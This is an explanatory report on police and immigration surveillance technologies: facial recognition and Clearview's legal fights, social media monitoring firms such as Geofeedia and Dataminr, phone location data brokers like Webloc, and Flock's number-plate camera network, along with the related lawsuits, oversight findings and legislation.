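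The Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated facial recognition law in December 2025. The following month the government announced it would increase the number of scanning vans from ten to fifty. Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Merseyside Police were preparing to scan faces in Liverpool with Home Office money, and the Metropolitan Police had given 100 officers face matching on their phones in a pilot. The EU's AI Act restricts live face scanning by police.

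### Lawsuits, fines and city bans

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get consent before collecting people's face templates, and lets people sue those that don't. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a suit over its photo-tagging feature. The ACLU sued Clearview under the same law, and in 2022 Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide. It also agreed not to provide the database to Illinois police for five years, and to stop offering officers free trials without their employers' approval.

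The settlement closed off Clearview's unusual route into police departments and most of its private market, leaving the company more dependent on government customers. These include the immigration agency ICE, according to Cushing and Masnick in *clearview*.

A separate class action sought compensation for people whose faces Clearview had collected. The company could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers negotiated a 23 per cent stake instead, then worth about $52 million. In July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the deal. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges wanted a representative of the nationwide group to have agreed to such "meager" benefits first. Bilyk (2026) reports in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* that the panel thought the deal served largely to preserve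 the lawyers' chance of a large payment.

European regulators have imposed large fines on Clearview for collecting faces without a legal basis.

| Country | Year | Fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | Clearview was still contesting it in October 2026 |
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying | No known payment |
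| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | No known payment |

Clearview has no office in the European Union, so regulators have little to seize. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb complained that the company had ignored the EU decisions, and asked Austrian prosecutors to act against its managers personally. In Britain, Clearview argues that its software does not monitor anyone's behaviour and so falls outside the law. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview also argues that an order to delete British faces could end its business. This is presumably because it cannot easily tell which faces are British.

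Regulators have had more success with agencies in their own countries. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police about €250,000 and ordered the force to train its staff, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation.

In the United States, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and about twenty cities and counties followed. Some places soon loosened their bans as crime rose. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. In 2021 Virginia prohibited local police from using it without the legislature's permission, then authorised it under conditions a year later. Police also found bans easy to avoid. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

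In the United States, a shop that misuses facial recognition can face stricter regulation than a police department, because the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers do not extend to police. In 2023 the commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology for five years, after the chain's system produced thousands of false matches and staff followed or searched innocent customers.

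### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers now use a phone app called Mobile Fortify for face matching. An officer photographs someone in the street, and the app searches several government databases. It can return the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration status. Homeland Security's AI inventory lists NEC as a supplier. The app draws on a system built to check travellers at borders (Techdirt, *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters*, 2025).

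A border officer photographs a traveller who stands still in good light and has handed over a passport, so the software often only has to confirm a stated identity. An officer on the street may be photographing someone whose face is turned away or half covered, with no name to check. NEC's good results in NIST's tests do not show how well the app works in those conditions.

404 Media reported in January 2026 that an officer had testified to scanning a woman twice during a raid in Oregon and getting two different names from the facial recognition app. Such errors are especially dangerous if officers trust the app over documents. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told his staff that a match was a "definitive" sign of someone's status and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate. ICE's reported position goes much further than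 British and American police policies, which generally treat a match as a lead.

People cannot refuse a scan, according to an internal privacy document that 404 Media obtained. Homeland Security keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens. The Metropolitan Police, by contrast, delete the data of passers-by who do not match.

Immigration agents used the app throughout Operation Metro Surge, a campaign in Minnesota in early 2026. The city of Minneapolis estimates that agents made 4,000 arrests during the campaign. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that the app helped turn immigration enforcement into a dragnet that also caught citizens. The paper's concern about Black migrants is consistent with the differences NIST has measured, but showing whether the app itself has this fault would require error rates from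 its use on the street.

ICE also plans to give local police a face-scanning app for checking immigration status, as Cox (2026) revealed in June in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. The app would search 250 million Homeland Security records and could reach more than 1,200 departments in 32 states, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). A city's ban on facial recognition might then have little effect if its officers could use a federal app.

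Illinois and Chicago challenged the use of Mobile Fortify in January 2026 as part of a wider lawsuit over immigration raids. In July three people who had observed immigration officers at work sued Homeland Security. Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026) reports their claim that the department illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of its trusted traveller programmes, which speed approved passengers through airports. If they are right, the software identified them correctly, so greater accuracy would not have prevented the harm.

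## Social media monitoring

Clearview AI copied photographs from social media so that its customers could identify people from their faces. Other companies collect posts, which police and immigration agencies use to find out where people are gathering or what they believe. Many of these companies first served businesses, such as brands that wanted to know what customers thought of them and hedge funds that wanted to trade on news before others heard it.

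### How the tools work

A monitoring company can get posts by paying a platform for a data feed. Some feeds return only posts that match a search, while Twitter's "firehose" carried every public post in real time. A company without a feed can use scraping software, which loads pages as a visitor would and copies them. Platforms generally forbid scraping and try to block it, so a feed is faster and more reliable. However, the platform can cut off a company's feed.

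The software then filters the posts by location and keyword. For example, police who want warning of violence near a city hall might draw a circle around the building on a map and search for posts containing "shoot". The software locates posts by the coordinates that some phones attach or by place names in the text. The search might return a threat to shoot the mayor, but also a complaint that begins "Shoot, I missed the bus" and a photographer's advertisement for a wedding shoot.

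Social media monitoring software uses a classifier that is meant to pick out threatening posts. Developers train the classifier on posts that people have labelled as threatening or harmless, and it then gives each new post a score. Banks use the same method to detect fraud from past payments, and marketing firms use it to measure sentiment, such as whether people like a new product. The software can also map who replies to whom, and it can find one person's accounts on several platforms by comparing user names, photographs and contacts, which is a form of entity resolution.

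Large language models have mainly changed how software analyses posts. An analyst can describe in a sentence what to look for, instead of listing keywords or labelling thousands of examples, and the model can apply the description in dozens of languages. It may recognise a threat that contains no violent words, and it can summarise years of a person's posts in seconds. Models can also help link an anonymous account to a person by combining clues such as a job and a home town, although the match may be wrong. Monitoring companies still need a feed or a scraper to obtain the posts.

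### Geofeedia

Geofeedia, a Chicago company, sold marketers, newsrooms and police a tool for searching social media posts by location. Splinter's *How Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter helped police target black activists* describes how a user selected an area and the software gathered the posts from it. Shops could use it to see what customers posted from their branches, and police to see who was posting from a demonstration. In April 2016 journalists reported that Geofeedia was among the companies that In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment firm, had backed without announcing it.

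That year the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) requested records from 63 Californian law enforcement agencies. Cagle (2016) set out the results in *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product*. Geofeedia claimed about 500 law enforcement and public safety clients. Its staff told police that the product had covered the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, "with great success", and the company referred to activist groups as "overt threats" in its marketing material. Police could follow a particular user or receive an alert when a post contained a chosen emoji.

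Police in Oakland and Baltimore used Geofeedia's tool to monitor protests. According to a case study that Geofeedia sent to other police forces, officers in Baltimore County ran photographs from social media through facial recognition during the unrest of 2015, found people with outstanding warrants and arrested them in the crowd.

The platforms had supplied the data under agreements with Geofeedia.

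| Platform | What Geofeedia received | Specific public ban on surveillance use | Access ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Public posts, with any attached location | No | 19 September 2016 |
| Facebook | Public posts on a chosen topic, from a feed meant for media companies and brands | No | 19 September 2016 |
| Twitter | Searches of its database of public posts | Yes | 11 October 2016 |

Twitter was the last of the three to act, although it was the only one with an explicit ban. It had tightened Geofeedia's contract in February, but in July Geofeedia was still advertising its product for monitoring protests. Twitter sent a cease-and-desist letter when it learned of this, and suspended Geofeedia's access on the day the ACLU published its findings. The ban gave Twitter grounds to act, but the evidence came from public records requests by outsiders.

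Losing access to the data badly damaged Geofeedia, which soon dismissed about half its staff. In March 2017 Facebook and Instagram banned in writing the use of their data for surveillance tools. These measures restricted developers rather than the police, so a force that had lost Geofeedia could look for another supplier.

### Dataminr

The Intercept (2020) reported that Dataminr, a New York company, designed its service to help hedge funds trade on the first signs of news. Its software and analysts scan posts and send customers short alerts. The CIA was an early investor, and Twitter once held a 5 per cent stake, according to Gizmodo.

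Twitter restricted Dataminr's government work in 2016 but did not cut off Dataminr's access to tweets. That year, Dataminr's contracts with US intelligence agencies ended, and fusion centres, where federal and local police share intelligence, lost a tool that had let them search billions of current and past tweets. ACLU's *Twitter Cuts Off Fusion Spy Centers' Access to Social Media Surveillance Tool* reports that Dataminr promised that government customers would get no data or features allowing "any form of surveillance". Police could still receive Dataminr's news alerts.

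After a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020, Dataminr alerted the city's police to posts about demonstrations, including one that read "Peaceful protest at Lake & Lyndale". The Intercept's *Police Surveilled George Floyd Protests With Help From Twitter-Affiliated Startup Dataminr* (2020) found that Dataminr staff kept a schedule of upcoming protests in dozens of places. The company no longer passed on the coordinates attached to tweets, but staff sometimes added a street address to an alert's caption. Twitter's rules at the time barred developers from "tracking, alerting, or monitoring" protests.

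Both companies denied that this was surveillance. Dataminr compared its alerts to a local news report about a blocked road. One of its executives, Jason Wilcox, told staff that Dataminr, unlike its competitors, did not follow individuals across platforms and record what they said over time. He added that its alerts also exposed abuses by police. Not tracking individuals does distinguish Dataminr from Geofeedia, whose customers could track a chosen user. But a source with knowledge of the work said that tracking protests meant tracking protesters, and a person who posts from a march has no control over what police do with the alert.

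Dataminr seems to have observed some limits. In December 2020 a lieutenant at the D.C. Metropolitan Police Department (2020) told the company of his or her understanding that it "cannot alert on planning or scheduling" of demonstrations, and asked instead about people planning to bring guns to Washington on 6 January. But the limit either did not last or did not apply everywhere. Dataminr alerted the US Marshals to abortion-rights protests in 2022, according to The Intercept (2023). Between October 2023 and April 2024 it told Los Angeles police about more than 50 protests, at least a dozen of them in advance, according to police emails reported by The Intercept (2025). In one case an account manager personally wrote to officers about a planned rally that the software had apparently missed.

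Twitter's rules ended police access to some powerful search tools, but they did not stop a company from watching protests for the police. Twitter and Dataminr decided between them what counted as surveillance, and neither would define the term. Someone whose post reached the police could not enforce the rules and would probably never know the police had received it.

### Screening visa holders and immigrants

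Immigration agencies can ask people to identify their own social media accounts. According to The Intercept (2019), the State Department has required this of nearly all visa applicants since 2019 and estimated that the rule would affect 14.7 million people a year.

In 2025 US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for residence and citizenship, proposed a similar requirement for more than three million people a year. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal research institute that opposed the plan, pointed out that it sometimes covered applicants' children, parents and former spouses, and that many of those affected were US citizens or lawful residents. The government has since approved the rule, according to Truthout's *USCIS Aims to Expand Social Media Surveillance of Immigrants and US Citizens*.

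The purpose of screening has also widened. Officials introduced it to find terrorists, but in August 2025 the administration told USCIS officers to treat "anti-American" views as an "overwhelmingly negative factor" in some applications. When CBS News asked the agency's director, Joseph Edlow, what this meant, he pointed to support for Hamas and other terrorist groups on university campuses. The same month, the State Department said it was continuously reviewing all 55 million US visa holders, including their social media.

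Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas and revoke their visas. CDT (2025), a digital rights group, cited the report in its objections to the USCIS plan. Support for Hamas is hard for any classifier to identify, because a short post expressing it can look very similar to one opposing the war in Gaza. Opposing the war is lawful political speech, and millions of Americans share that view.

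### ICE's monitoring contracts

Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) reported that ICE had asked companies that year how they would run a round-the-clock monitoring programme. Wired described a plan for nearly 30 contractors at centres in Vermont and California to search for people ICE wanted to arrest. They would have 30 minutes to complete the most urgent cases. Truthout reported that they would search platforms including Google+, although Google had closed that service to the public in 2019.

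ICE buys social media monitoring software from several companies. Zignal Labs, which began by tracking media coverage for political campaigns and brands, won a $5.7 million deal in September 2025 through a reseller. PenLink supplies a social media tool called Tangles and a phone location product. DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023) describes an earlier tool, GOST, as software for ICE's visa security and counterterrorism units. 404 Media reported that GOST ranked people from 1 to 100 by their relevance to an officer's search.

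The contractors' work may now extend well beyond people ICE wants to deport. In December 2026, the Christian Science Monitor and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an investigation of ICE documents. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the agency planned to watch "all social media activities" in real time and sought daily reports of "negative references to ICE". Contractors may build profiles that include people's locations and deleted messages, according to *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026). *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (YAC News, 2026) reports that ICE hired Amivero for the work on an order worth up to $8.19 million, but YAC News is a little-known outlet.

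ICE says it aims to identify threats and dangerous activities that could disrupt its lawful work. Threats against officers are a legitimate concern for any police agency, and people do post them publicly. But a log of negative references would consist mostly of criticism, which an agency looking for threats has no obvious need to record.

A New Republic article that Artistlike reposted on Substack identifies the central document as a privacy impact assessment. If so, ICE completed the step that appears to be missing for its ELITE app, and the assessment described the monitoring without preventing it. *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that ICE said people can opt out by not posting.

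### Whether screening works

Homeland Security began testing large-scale screening after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. Senators asked why officials had not checked the wife's social media before she received a visa. The FBI later said that the couple's messages about jihad had been private, so a check of public posts would not have revealed them.

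The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed the department's early pilots in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017). In one, USCIS used a tool developed with the Pentagon's research agency to find refugee applicants' social media accounts. The accounts it returned did not always belong to the applicants, so officers had to check them by hand. USCIS concluded that manual review was better at finding accounts, but it had never decided how accurate the tool needed to be. ICE chose what to measure in its own pilot but had no plan for using the measurements to judge whether screening worked. The inspector general concluded that pilots without criteria for success were a poor basis for a department-wide programme.

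USCIS also tested commercial software on people who had entered on fiancé visas. Records in USCIS (2020) describe three techniques: searching by hand, using one product's scores to choose cases for review, and using another product to filter posts by place and keyword. The department had considered more than 16 companies. The agency blacked out the results before releasing the records.

According to a late 2016 department brief described in CDT (2019), applicants' social media accounts gave no "clear, articulable links to national security concerns" in three of four refugee programmes, even for applicants whom other checks had identified as possible threats. This is stronger evidence against the screening than the poor matching, because it suggests that officers learned little even when they found the right account.

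Later reviews reached similar conclusions. The Knight First Amendment Institute obtained intelligence documents about the State Department's collection of social media account names. According to one document, apparently from the National Counterterrorism Center, collecting the names had "very little impact" on screening. Some officials worried that admitting this publicly would make it harder to collect the names in future.

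The department can fairly reply that the pilots are old. It told the inspector general that neither government nor industry could screen at scale when they began, and language models now read posts far better than the software of 2016. But better software does not stop people from hiding their accounts. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting* accepts that social media contains useful information, but notes that a terrorist can give officials a false or incomplete list of accounts. A system that rarely finds terrorists may still be quite effective at finding critics. Screening for opinions is much easier because people have little reason to hide lawful ones until they learn that officials are looking.

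Evidence on how useful social media alerts are to police is mostly anecdotal. Early warning of a fire or shooting is useful, but Dataminr also sent Los Angeles police angry posts by Taylor Swift fans about Ticketmaster, under the heading "L.A. Threats and Disruptions". Collecting more posts would not have corrected the intelligence failure before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security received many warnings drawn from public posts, but a Senate committee staff report later found that they had failed to assess them properly.

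### Public posts and free speech

Agencies argue that people who post publicly have no reasonable expectation of privacy. On this view, an officer may read a public post without a warrant, just as they may read a poster on a wall. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *DOC SOCIETY et al v. POMPEO et al* (2023) recounts that the State Department, responding to public comments on its plan to collect visa applicants' account names, said it would collect only what applicants had shared publicly. The department did acknowledge that applicants who used a pseudonym would lose their anonymity. Dataminr similarly says that it shows police only what an ordinary user could find.

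The argument is sound for a single post, but its critics reply that collecting posts at scale gives the government a power that no individual reader has. Dataminr claims in its marketing that 30,000 people working around the clock could process only 1 per cent of the data it takes in each day, which implies that processing all of it would take three million people. The German Constitutional Court accepted reasoning similar to the critics' in its 2023 judgment on police databases.

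*Carpenter* gives critics less support here, because posting is a more deliberate choice than sharing a phone's location. But the choice to post publicly is not always free. In June 2025 the State Department told student visa applicants to make their accounts public so that officials could inspect them.

The stronger objection is that some people will stop writing if they expect officials to read what they write and act on it, including people who have done nothing wrong. Johnetta Elzie, who helped organise the Ferguson protests, told Complex (2016) that she usually no longer announced which protests she would attend, because police became more aggressive towards everyone there. Such accounts are credible but do not show how common the effect is. In 2016 Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, provided firmer evidence by showing that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell after Edward Snowden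 revealed the NSA's mass surveillance. His study measured reading, though, which is less risky than posting under one's own name.

American courts have been reluctant to act on this effect alone. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over the Army's monitoring of political activity merely because knowing about it discouraged them from speaking. Two documentary film organisations challenged the visa rule in 2019, saying that it led their members to censor themselves. A judge dismissed the case in August 2023, and mobilework.law (2023) reports that he found no valid claim under the First Amendment or administrative law. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the documents about the rule's ineffectiveness only after the ruling.

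Plaintiffs can now point to more concrete harm, because the government has openly arrested non-citizens and revoked visas over political speech. Three labour unions have sued the State Department and Homeland Security for monitoring and suppressing particular viewpoints online. EFF (2026) announced that Judge Alvin Hellerstein had allowed their case to proceed on 1 October 2026. He has not yet decided whether the monitoring is lawful.

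## Phone location data and number-plate cameras

People who object to social media monitoring can stop posting, but they would find it much harder to travel without leaving records through their phones and number plates. Penlink, which supplies the social media tool Tangles to ICE, also sells Webloc, a product that shows where phones have been.

Agencies usually buy phone location records. Flock Safety, a number-plate camera company, first sold to neighbourhood associations, and police get records from its cameras largely because its customers share them.

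### From a weather app to an agency's screen

Apple's and Google's phone software gives each phone an advertising ID, a string of characters that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Suppose a woman opens a free weather app and lets it use her location. While the screen loads, an advertising exchange auctions the ad space on it. To help bidders decide what to offer, the exchange sends them her advertising ID, her location, the time and perhaps her age, gender and interests.

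The auction takes less than a second. One company wins and shows her an advertisement, but dozens or hundreds of others may have received the record, and no technical barrier stops them from keeping it. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, estimates that the advertising system broadcasts an average European's data a few hundred times a day.

Tracking software that the app's developer has built in, sometimes in return for payment, can also send her location to a data broker without an auction. Apple now makes apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, so brokers concentrate on apps that need a location to work, such as weather, navigation and dating apps.

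US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has acknowledged receiving location data from both sources during a pilot between 2019 and 2021, according to *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study of intelligence purchasing from the European think tank Interface. CBP bought some of the data directly from a broker and accessed the rest through two commercial platforms.

Venntel was one of the brokers that supplied federal agencies. Its parent company, Gravy Analytics, claimed to process 17 billion location records a day from about a billion devices. Babel Street's Locate X made such data easy to search. A user could draw a boundary on a map, see which phones had been inside it, and follow one of them elsewhere. In October 2024, 404 Media and other outlets reported that an investigator for a privacy company had obtained a trial of Locate X and, in a demonstration, followed a phone from Alabama,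 where abortion is illegal, to a clinic in Florida and back to a probable home.

Webloc works in a similar way. Documents that Citizen Lab obtained describe records from up to 500 million devices, updated every four to 24 hours, with a history of up to three years. A user can search for phones that were in two places within a certain period, or receive an alert when a phone enters an area. Penlink told Citizen Lab that Webloc holds only locations tied to device identifiers, and that its suppliers obtain phone users' consent. Citizen Lab could not verify this or establish where Penlink now gets its data.

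### How a phone without a name identifies its owner

Phone location data can identify people without naming them, because most people spend their nights at one address and their working days at another, and few others share both. Sellers often describe the data as anonymous because the records contain an advertising ID instead of a name.

Suppose 40 phones are in the woman's block of flats at night and, during the day, 2,000 of the city's 500,000 phones, or one in 250, are at the hospital where she works. If where people live is unrelated to where they work, the other 39 phones in the block will include 39 ÷ 250, or about 0.16, hospital phones on average. A phone found at both places is therefore probably hers, and a staff list or property record can supply the name. The estimate would be less reliable for a block next door to the hospital, where many of her colleagues might live.

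In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the mobile phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

Webloc's heat maps show where a phone usually is by day and by night. A 2021 sales document advises analysts to use them to work out where a person lives and works. Police in Tucson, Arizona, did this in 2023 while investigating a series of thefts and burglaries. They searched for phones that had been near the scenes and found an apartment the phones returned to after each crime and the bar where a suspect worked.

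Tucson's police had bought the software for sex trafficking investigations, with money from a state border security fund. They also used it to investigate the theft of thousands of dollars' worth of cigarettes, and to monitor protests when presidential candidates visited. The cigarette case shows that the tool can help solve crimes, but also how quickly police can start using it for other purposes.

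Much of the data is inaccurate, as the advertising industry admits. Citizen Lab argues that this hardly matters for targeted surveillance, as long as the target's phone is in the data. But an inaccurate record could make someone a suspect by wrongly placing them near a burglary.

### Whether buying the data requires a warrant

Federal agencies argue that buying location data is not a search, so the Fourth Amendment does not restrict it. The broker sells voluntarily, they say, and the phone's owner agreed to share her location with the app. Advertisers and foreign governments can buy similar data, so on this view it would be strange to forbid only the police from buying it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which took this view, told senators in 2021 that its staff had searched Americans' phone locations five times in two and a half years.

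A gap in federal law makes many of these sales possible. An American participant at a workshop held by Interface explained that companies generally need a court order to give location data directly to the government, but may give it to other private companies. A company can therefore pass the data to a broker, which can sell it to the government.

Critics reply that the reasoning in *Carpenter* also applies to purchased records, because they reveal as much as records that police demand. That case concerned seven days of records, while Webloc offers three years. They also doubt that someone who lets a weather app find her town has meaningfully agreed to let the police track her.

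The government's reading of the law is still defensible because the Supreme Court has not ruled on data purchases. But the critics have the better argument about what a warrant is for, because a judge's approval offers little protection if an agency can buy the same information without it.

### What official reviews found

In 2021 Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, asked a panel of advisers to examine how intelligence agencies used commercially available information. The panel's report, ODNI (2022), remained secret until June 2023. The panel found that agencies were collecting a significant amount of such data, and that its wide availability also exposed the United States to foreign spies, according to *ODNI Report Reveals 'Significant' Privacy Concerns for U.S. Citizens* (Pompilio, 2023). CBS News reported that the panel also warned that, even with controls, the data could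 let the government see into private lives to an extent that "may exceed our constitutional traditions".

The panel recommended that agencies first catalogue what they were buying, which suggests that they did not fully know. In May 2024 Haines's office published common rules that required extra safeguards for sensitive data. In an accompanying statement, the office acknowledged that data that seems harmless alone can raise serious privacy concerns once agencies combine and analyse it (ODNI, 2024). But the rules did not require a warrant, and the agencies apply them to themselves.

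DHS Office of Inspector General (2023) concluded that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had broken the E-Government Act by buying and using phone location data without approved privacy impact assessments. The finding did not settle whether the agencies also needed warrants. The report also described a CBP employee who had used the data to track co-workers for no investigative purpose.

ICE initially refused to stop using the data while it prepared an assessment, according to FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data*. It later said it had stopped in late 2023. CBP's assessment, DHS (2024), describes what a small number of staff had done with the data since December 2018, but CBP published it almost a year after that use had ended.

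In September 2025 ICE bought Tangles and Webloc licences worth up to $2.3 million. The inspector general, who can expose breaches of the law but cannot stop an agency from signing another contract, had also recommended a department-wide policy on such data. That recommendation was still open a year after ICE's purchase, according to *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open* (2026). In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for a new investigation into the purchases.

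### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and it has used this power against sellers of phone location data. Its orders bind the companies below.

| Company | Final order | What the FTC alleged | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Mode, later Outlogic | 2024 | Sold data showing visits to sensitive places, and did not tell users that government contractors would receive it | No sale of sensitive location data |
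| InMarket | 2024 | Used locations for advertising without proper consent | No sale of precise location data |
| Gravy Analytics and Venntel | 2025 | Sold data without verifying consent, including to government customers | No sale or use of sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement |
| Mobilewalla | 2025 | Kept data from advertising auctions, including ones it had not won | No collection from auctions for other purposes |

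Sensitive places include clinics, churches and shelters. The exceptions in the Venntel order matter because government agencies were Venntel's main market. The orders have probably had some influence on other companies, since Penlink says its suppliers filter out sensitive locations in line with the FTC's requirements. But a filter that removes visits to a clinic may leave the location records from nights and working days that identify the phone's owner.

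### Congress and the data broker loophole

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it.

In 2026 supporters tried to attach a ban to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and the collection also picks up Americans who communicate with them. Section 702 does not govern purchases from brokers, but security officials badly want it renewed, which gives privacy advocates some leverage.

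Warren Davidson, a Republican representative, proposed an amendment in April to ban federal purchases of Americans' data from brokers. His office's *Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans' Data* (2026) based the case for it on *Carpenter*. Later that month the House voted 235 to 191 to extend Section 702 for three years without requiring a warrant to search for Americans' communications, as Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026) reported. The extension did not become law. Tucker's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that attempts at a temporary extension also failed, with opposition from both parties. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

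Collection has continued because a court approved a year of it in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that it can probably run until 17 March 2027. Intelligence leaders want Congress to restore the law before then, possibly through the annual defence bill. A coalition of 27 groups objected in November, and some of its supporters also demanded a ban on purchases from brokers (Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026)). Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought such changes for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026)).

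Senator Wyden's preferred bill combines a four-year renewal with the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The relevant section of the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), from Wyden's office, refers to purchases by federal law enforcement, so it may not cover the city and county police forces that buy Webloc. Congress had not banned such purchases by early December. In 2025, Montana became the first state to pass its own ban.

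### European agencies' purchases

European agencies also buy this kind of data, and their overseers know little about it. Citizen Lab and the news outlet VSquare reported that Hungary's domestic intelligence service has used Webloc since at least 2022, the first confirmed case in Europe. Austria's interior ministry bought Tangles but would not say whether it also uses Webloc.

Interface surveyed intelligence overseers from eleven democracies, mostly European. All but one delegation said that nobody tells them when an agency signs a new data contract, and none has binding power to block one. Half reported that some purchases need prior authorisation, but delegations from only two countries said that an independent body had a role in giving it. No delegation had audited how agencies share purchased data with others.

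Even a clear finding against an agency may change little. Norway's oversight committee concluded that the country's intelligence service had no adequate legal basis for buying communications metadata. The defence ministry responded by applying its rules for openly available information to the purchases. Dutch overseers criticised agencies' data purchases in 2018 and again in 2024, when the agencies relied on bought data much more. The government announced improvements in 2025.

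The overseers also have difficulty inspecting data that stays on a supplier's servers. An agency using such a service may never hold a copy, so it cannot delete someone's records itself, and the supplier may be able to infer whom the agency is investigating. Agencies that buy from location data brokers also help to finance a trade that exposes their own employees. German journalists obtained 3.6 billion location records from one broker and found the movements of military and intelligence staff among them.

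### Flock Safety's camera network

Flock Safety, founded in Atlanta in 2017, puts cameras on poles beside roads. Each camera photographs passing vehicles, and software reads their number plates and records features such as colour, make and roof racks. Police can search for a plate, or for a description such as a white pickup with a ladder. The system can also alert them when a camera photographs a plate on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. By default, Flock deletes the images after 30 days.

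Homeowners' associations bought Flock's first cameras to deter burglars. Shops followed, including the hardware chains Home Depot and Lowe's, as did thousands of police forces. A private customer can give the local police access to its cameras, and a police force can share its own with other forces. Flock also offers a nationwide search, but only to forces that let the others search their cameras, so a small town's police can search tens of thousands of cameras by sharing a few.

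#### What the audit logs showed

Flock records every search, along with the officer's agency, the time and the reason the officer enters. The search also appears in the log of each force whose cameras it covers. One town's log can therefore show searches by police across the country, and journalists can request it under public records laws.

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that the log from Danville, Illinois, contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or that appeared to concern immigration. ICE had no contract with Flock, so officers were in effect lending ICE their access. University of Washington researchers found that at least eight police agencies in Washington state had shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol, and that the Border Patrol had searched the data of at least ten others that had not explicitly agreed.

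The same month, a log entry showed that a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, giving the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, and Flock called the reporting misleading. Documents released later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation into the foetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman, but the prosecutors said they could not.

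The Electronic Frontier Foundation then analysed 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies and found that over 50 had run searches connected with protests. Logs have also exposed misuse for personal ends. In Sedgwick, Kansas, a police chief used the cameras 228 times to track his former girlfriend and her new partner.

#### Cancelled contracts and state laws

In August 2025, Illinois officials found that CBP had been able to search Flock cameras in the state, although Illinois law forbids sharing plate data for immigration enforcement. Flock had given CBP access under an undisclosed pilot programme, which weakened its argument that customers own their data and choose whom to share it with. Flock then suspended its federal pilots.

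Many places have since ended their contracts with Flock. The ACLU counted more than 55 localities that did so in a year (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*). By late August 2026, the campaign group Secure Justice had counted 214 cities and counties that had left since 2021, 90 of them that month (TechSpot, 2026, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*). Both groups oppose the cameras, but cancellations are fairly easy to check.

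Some departures may be temporary. Los Angeles police let their Flock contract expire in July while seeking stronger data protections, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Opponents and privacy advocates react after LAPD ends its contract with Flock* (2026) describes the contract as over "at least for now".

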